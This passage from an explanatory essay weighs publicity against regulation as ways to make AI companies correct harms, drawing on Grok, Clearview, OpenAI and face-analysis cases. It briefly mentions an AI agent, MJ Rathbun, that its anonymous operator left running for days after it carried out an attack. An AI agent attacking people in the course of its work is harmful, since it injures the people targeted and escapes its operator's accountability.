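Publicity worked fastest when anyone could see the harm. A user who disliked Grok's answer could post a screenshot, and others could ask Grok the same question. A woman in Clearview's database usually doesn't learn that a police officer has searched for her face, so she has nothing to show a journalist. Even if she is wrongfully arrested, she may not find out which software suggested her name.

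People also need to know who the operator is. X, OpenAI and IBM couldn't disown their products. MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator could leave the agent running for days after the attack. The makers of small "nudify" apps can probably relaunch under another name. This may be why the Commission turned to the companies that help people find such apps. As the ban took effect, it asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting users, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*.

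Finally, somebody must be able to punish the operator for ignoring the complaint. OpenAI's customers could cancel their subscriptions, and buyers of face-analysis software could compare Microsoft with IBM. X had less to fear from its users, some of whom wanted the pictures, but regulators could fine it and countries could block it. Clearview's customers, however, were content, and European regulators couldn't collect the fines they imposed on it.

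These conditions leave out the cost of the remedy. OpenAI only had to bring back a model it already had, and xAI could delete a few lines of instructions. The face-analysis companies' repairs made their products more accurate. Restricting Grok's image editor was less attractive, because the feature brought in users and X had made it part of a paid subscription. Clearview says that obeying the British deletion order would put it out of business, so public shame was unlikely to persuade it. These cases suggest that publicity is more likely to make a company correct a mistake than stop a profitable practice, whatever the company's reputation.

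A company's concern for its reputation can also change with its owner. In 2021 Twitter stopped using its biased cropping software for most previews, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes, after its own researchers confirmed the users' complaints. Musk bought the company the next year and dismissed most of that research team. By the time of the Grok scandal, the platform had been renamed X and had far fewer people whose job was to investigate such complaints.

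People who prefer publicity and people who prefer law are therefore both partly right. Publicity got a first response from every company except Clearview, usually faster than a regulator could have acted. But months later only officials were still checking X, and only a court could stop Clearview from selling to shops. Publicity and law also work together. American senators and civil rights groups cited Gender Shades in letters to federal agencies and companies, and several cities later restricted face recognition through local ordinances like San Francisco's. In November 2026 Ofcom proposed requiring platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, which would give victims a remedy even if no newspaper covered their case.

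### How far these cases can be trusted

These cases are all famous, which makes them a biased sample. If most complaints about faulty systems got nowhere, hardly anyone but the users who complained would know. Three of the cases also concern the same chatbot, and Musk may well react to criticism differently from other owners. In an example from Shen and colleagues, Booking.com lowered its misleadingly high minimum score although few outsiders had noticed the complaints, which suggests that publicity isn't always necessary.

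The effect of publicity is also hard to separate from the threat of legal action. X announced its block on 14 January, two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and while other governments were threatening to act. Users, reporters and regulators were all pressing X at once, and outsiders can't tell which of them prompted the block. The effect of publicity is clearer in the May and July episodes, because xAI changed Grok within a day, when officials had hardly had time to react. But xAI also had the least to lose from those changes, so they are little evidence of what publicity could do where the company had more to lose.

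The cases show that publicity sometimes gets quick results and that it can fail for years against a company like Clearview, but they don't show how often it works or which condition matters most. Researchers could learn more by starting with faults instead of scandals. For example, they could find the same kind of fault in a hundred products, publicise fifty chosen at random, report the other fifty only to the companies, and test all of them again after six months and after two years. The experiment would be defensible only for fairly minor faults, because the researchers would have to keep quiet for two years about faults that might be hurting people.
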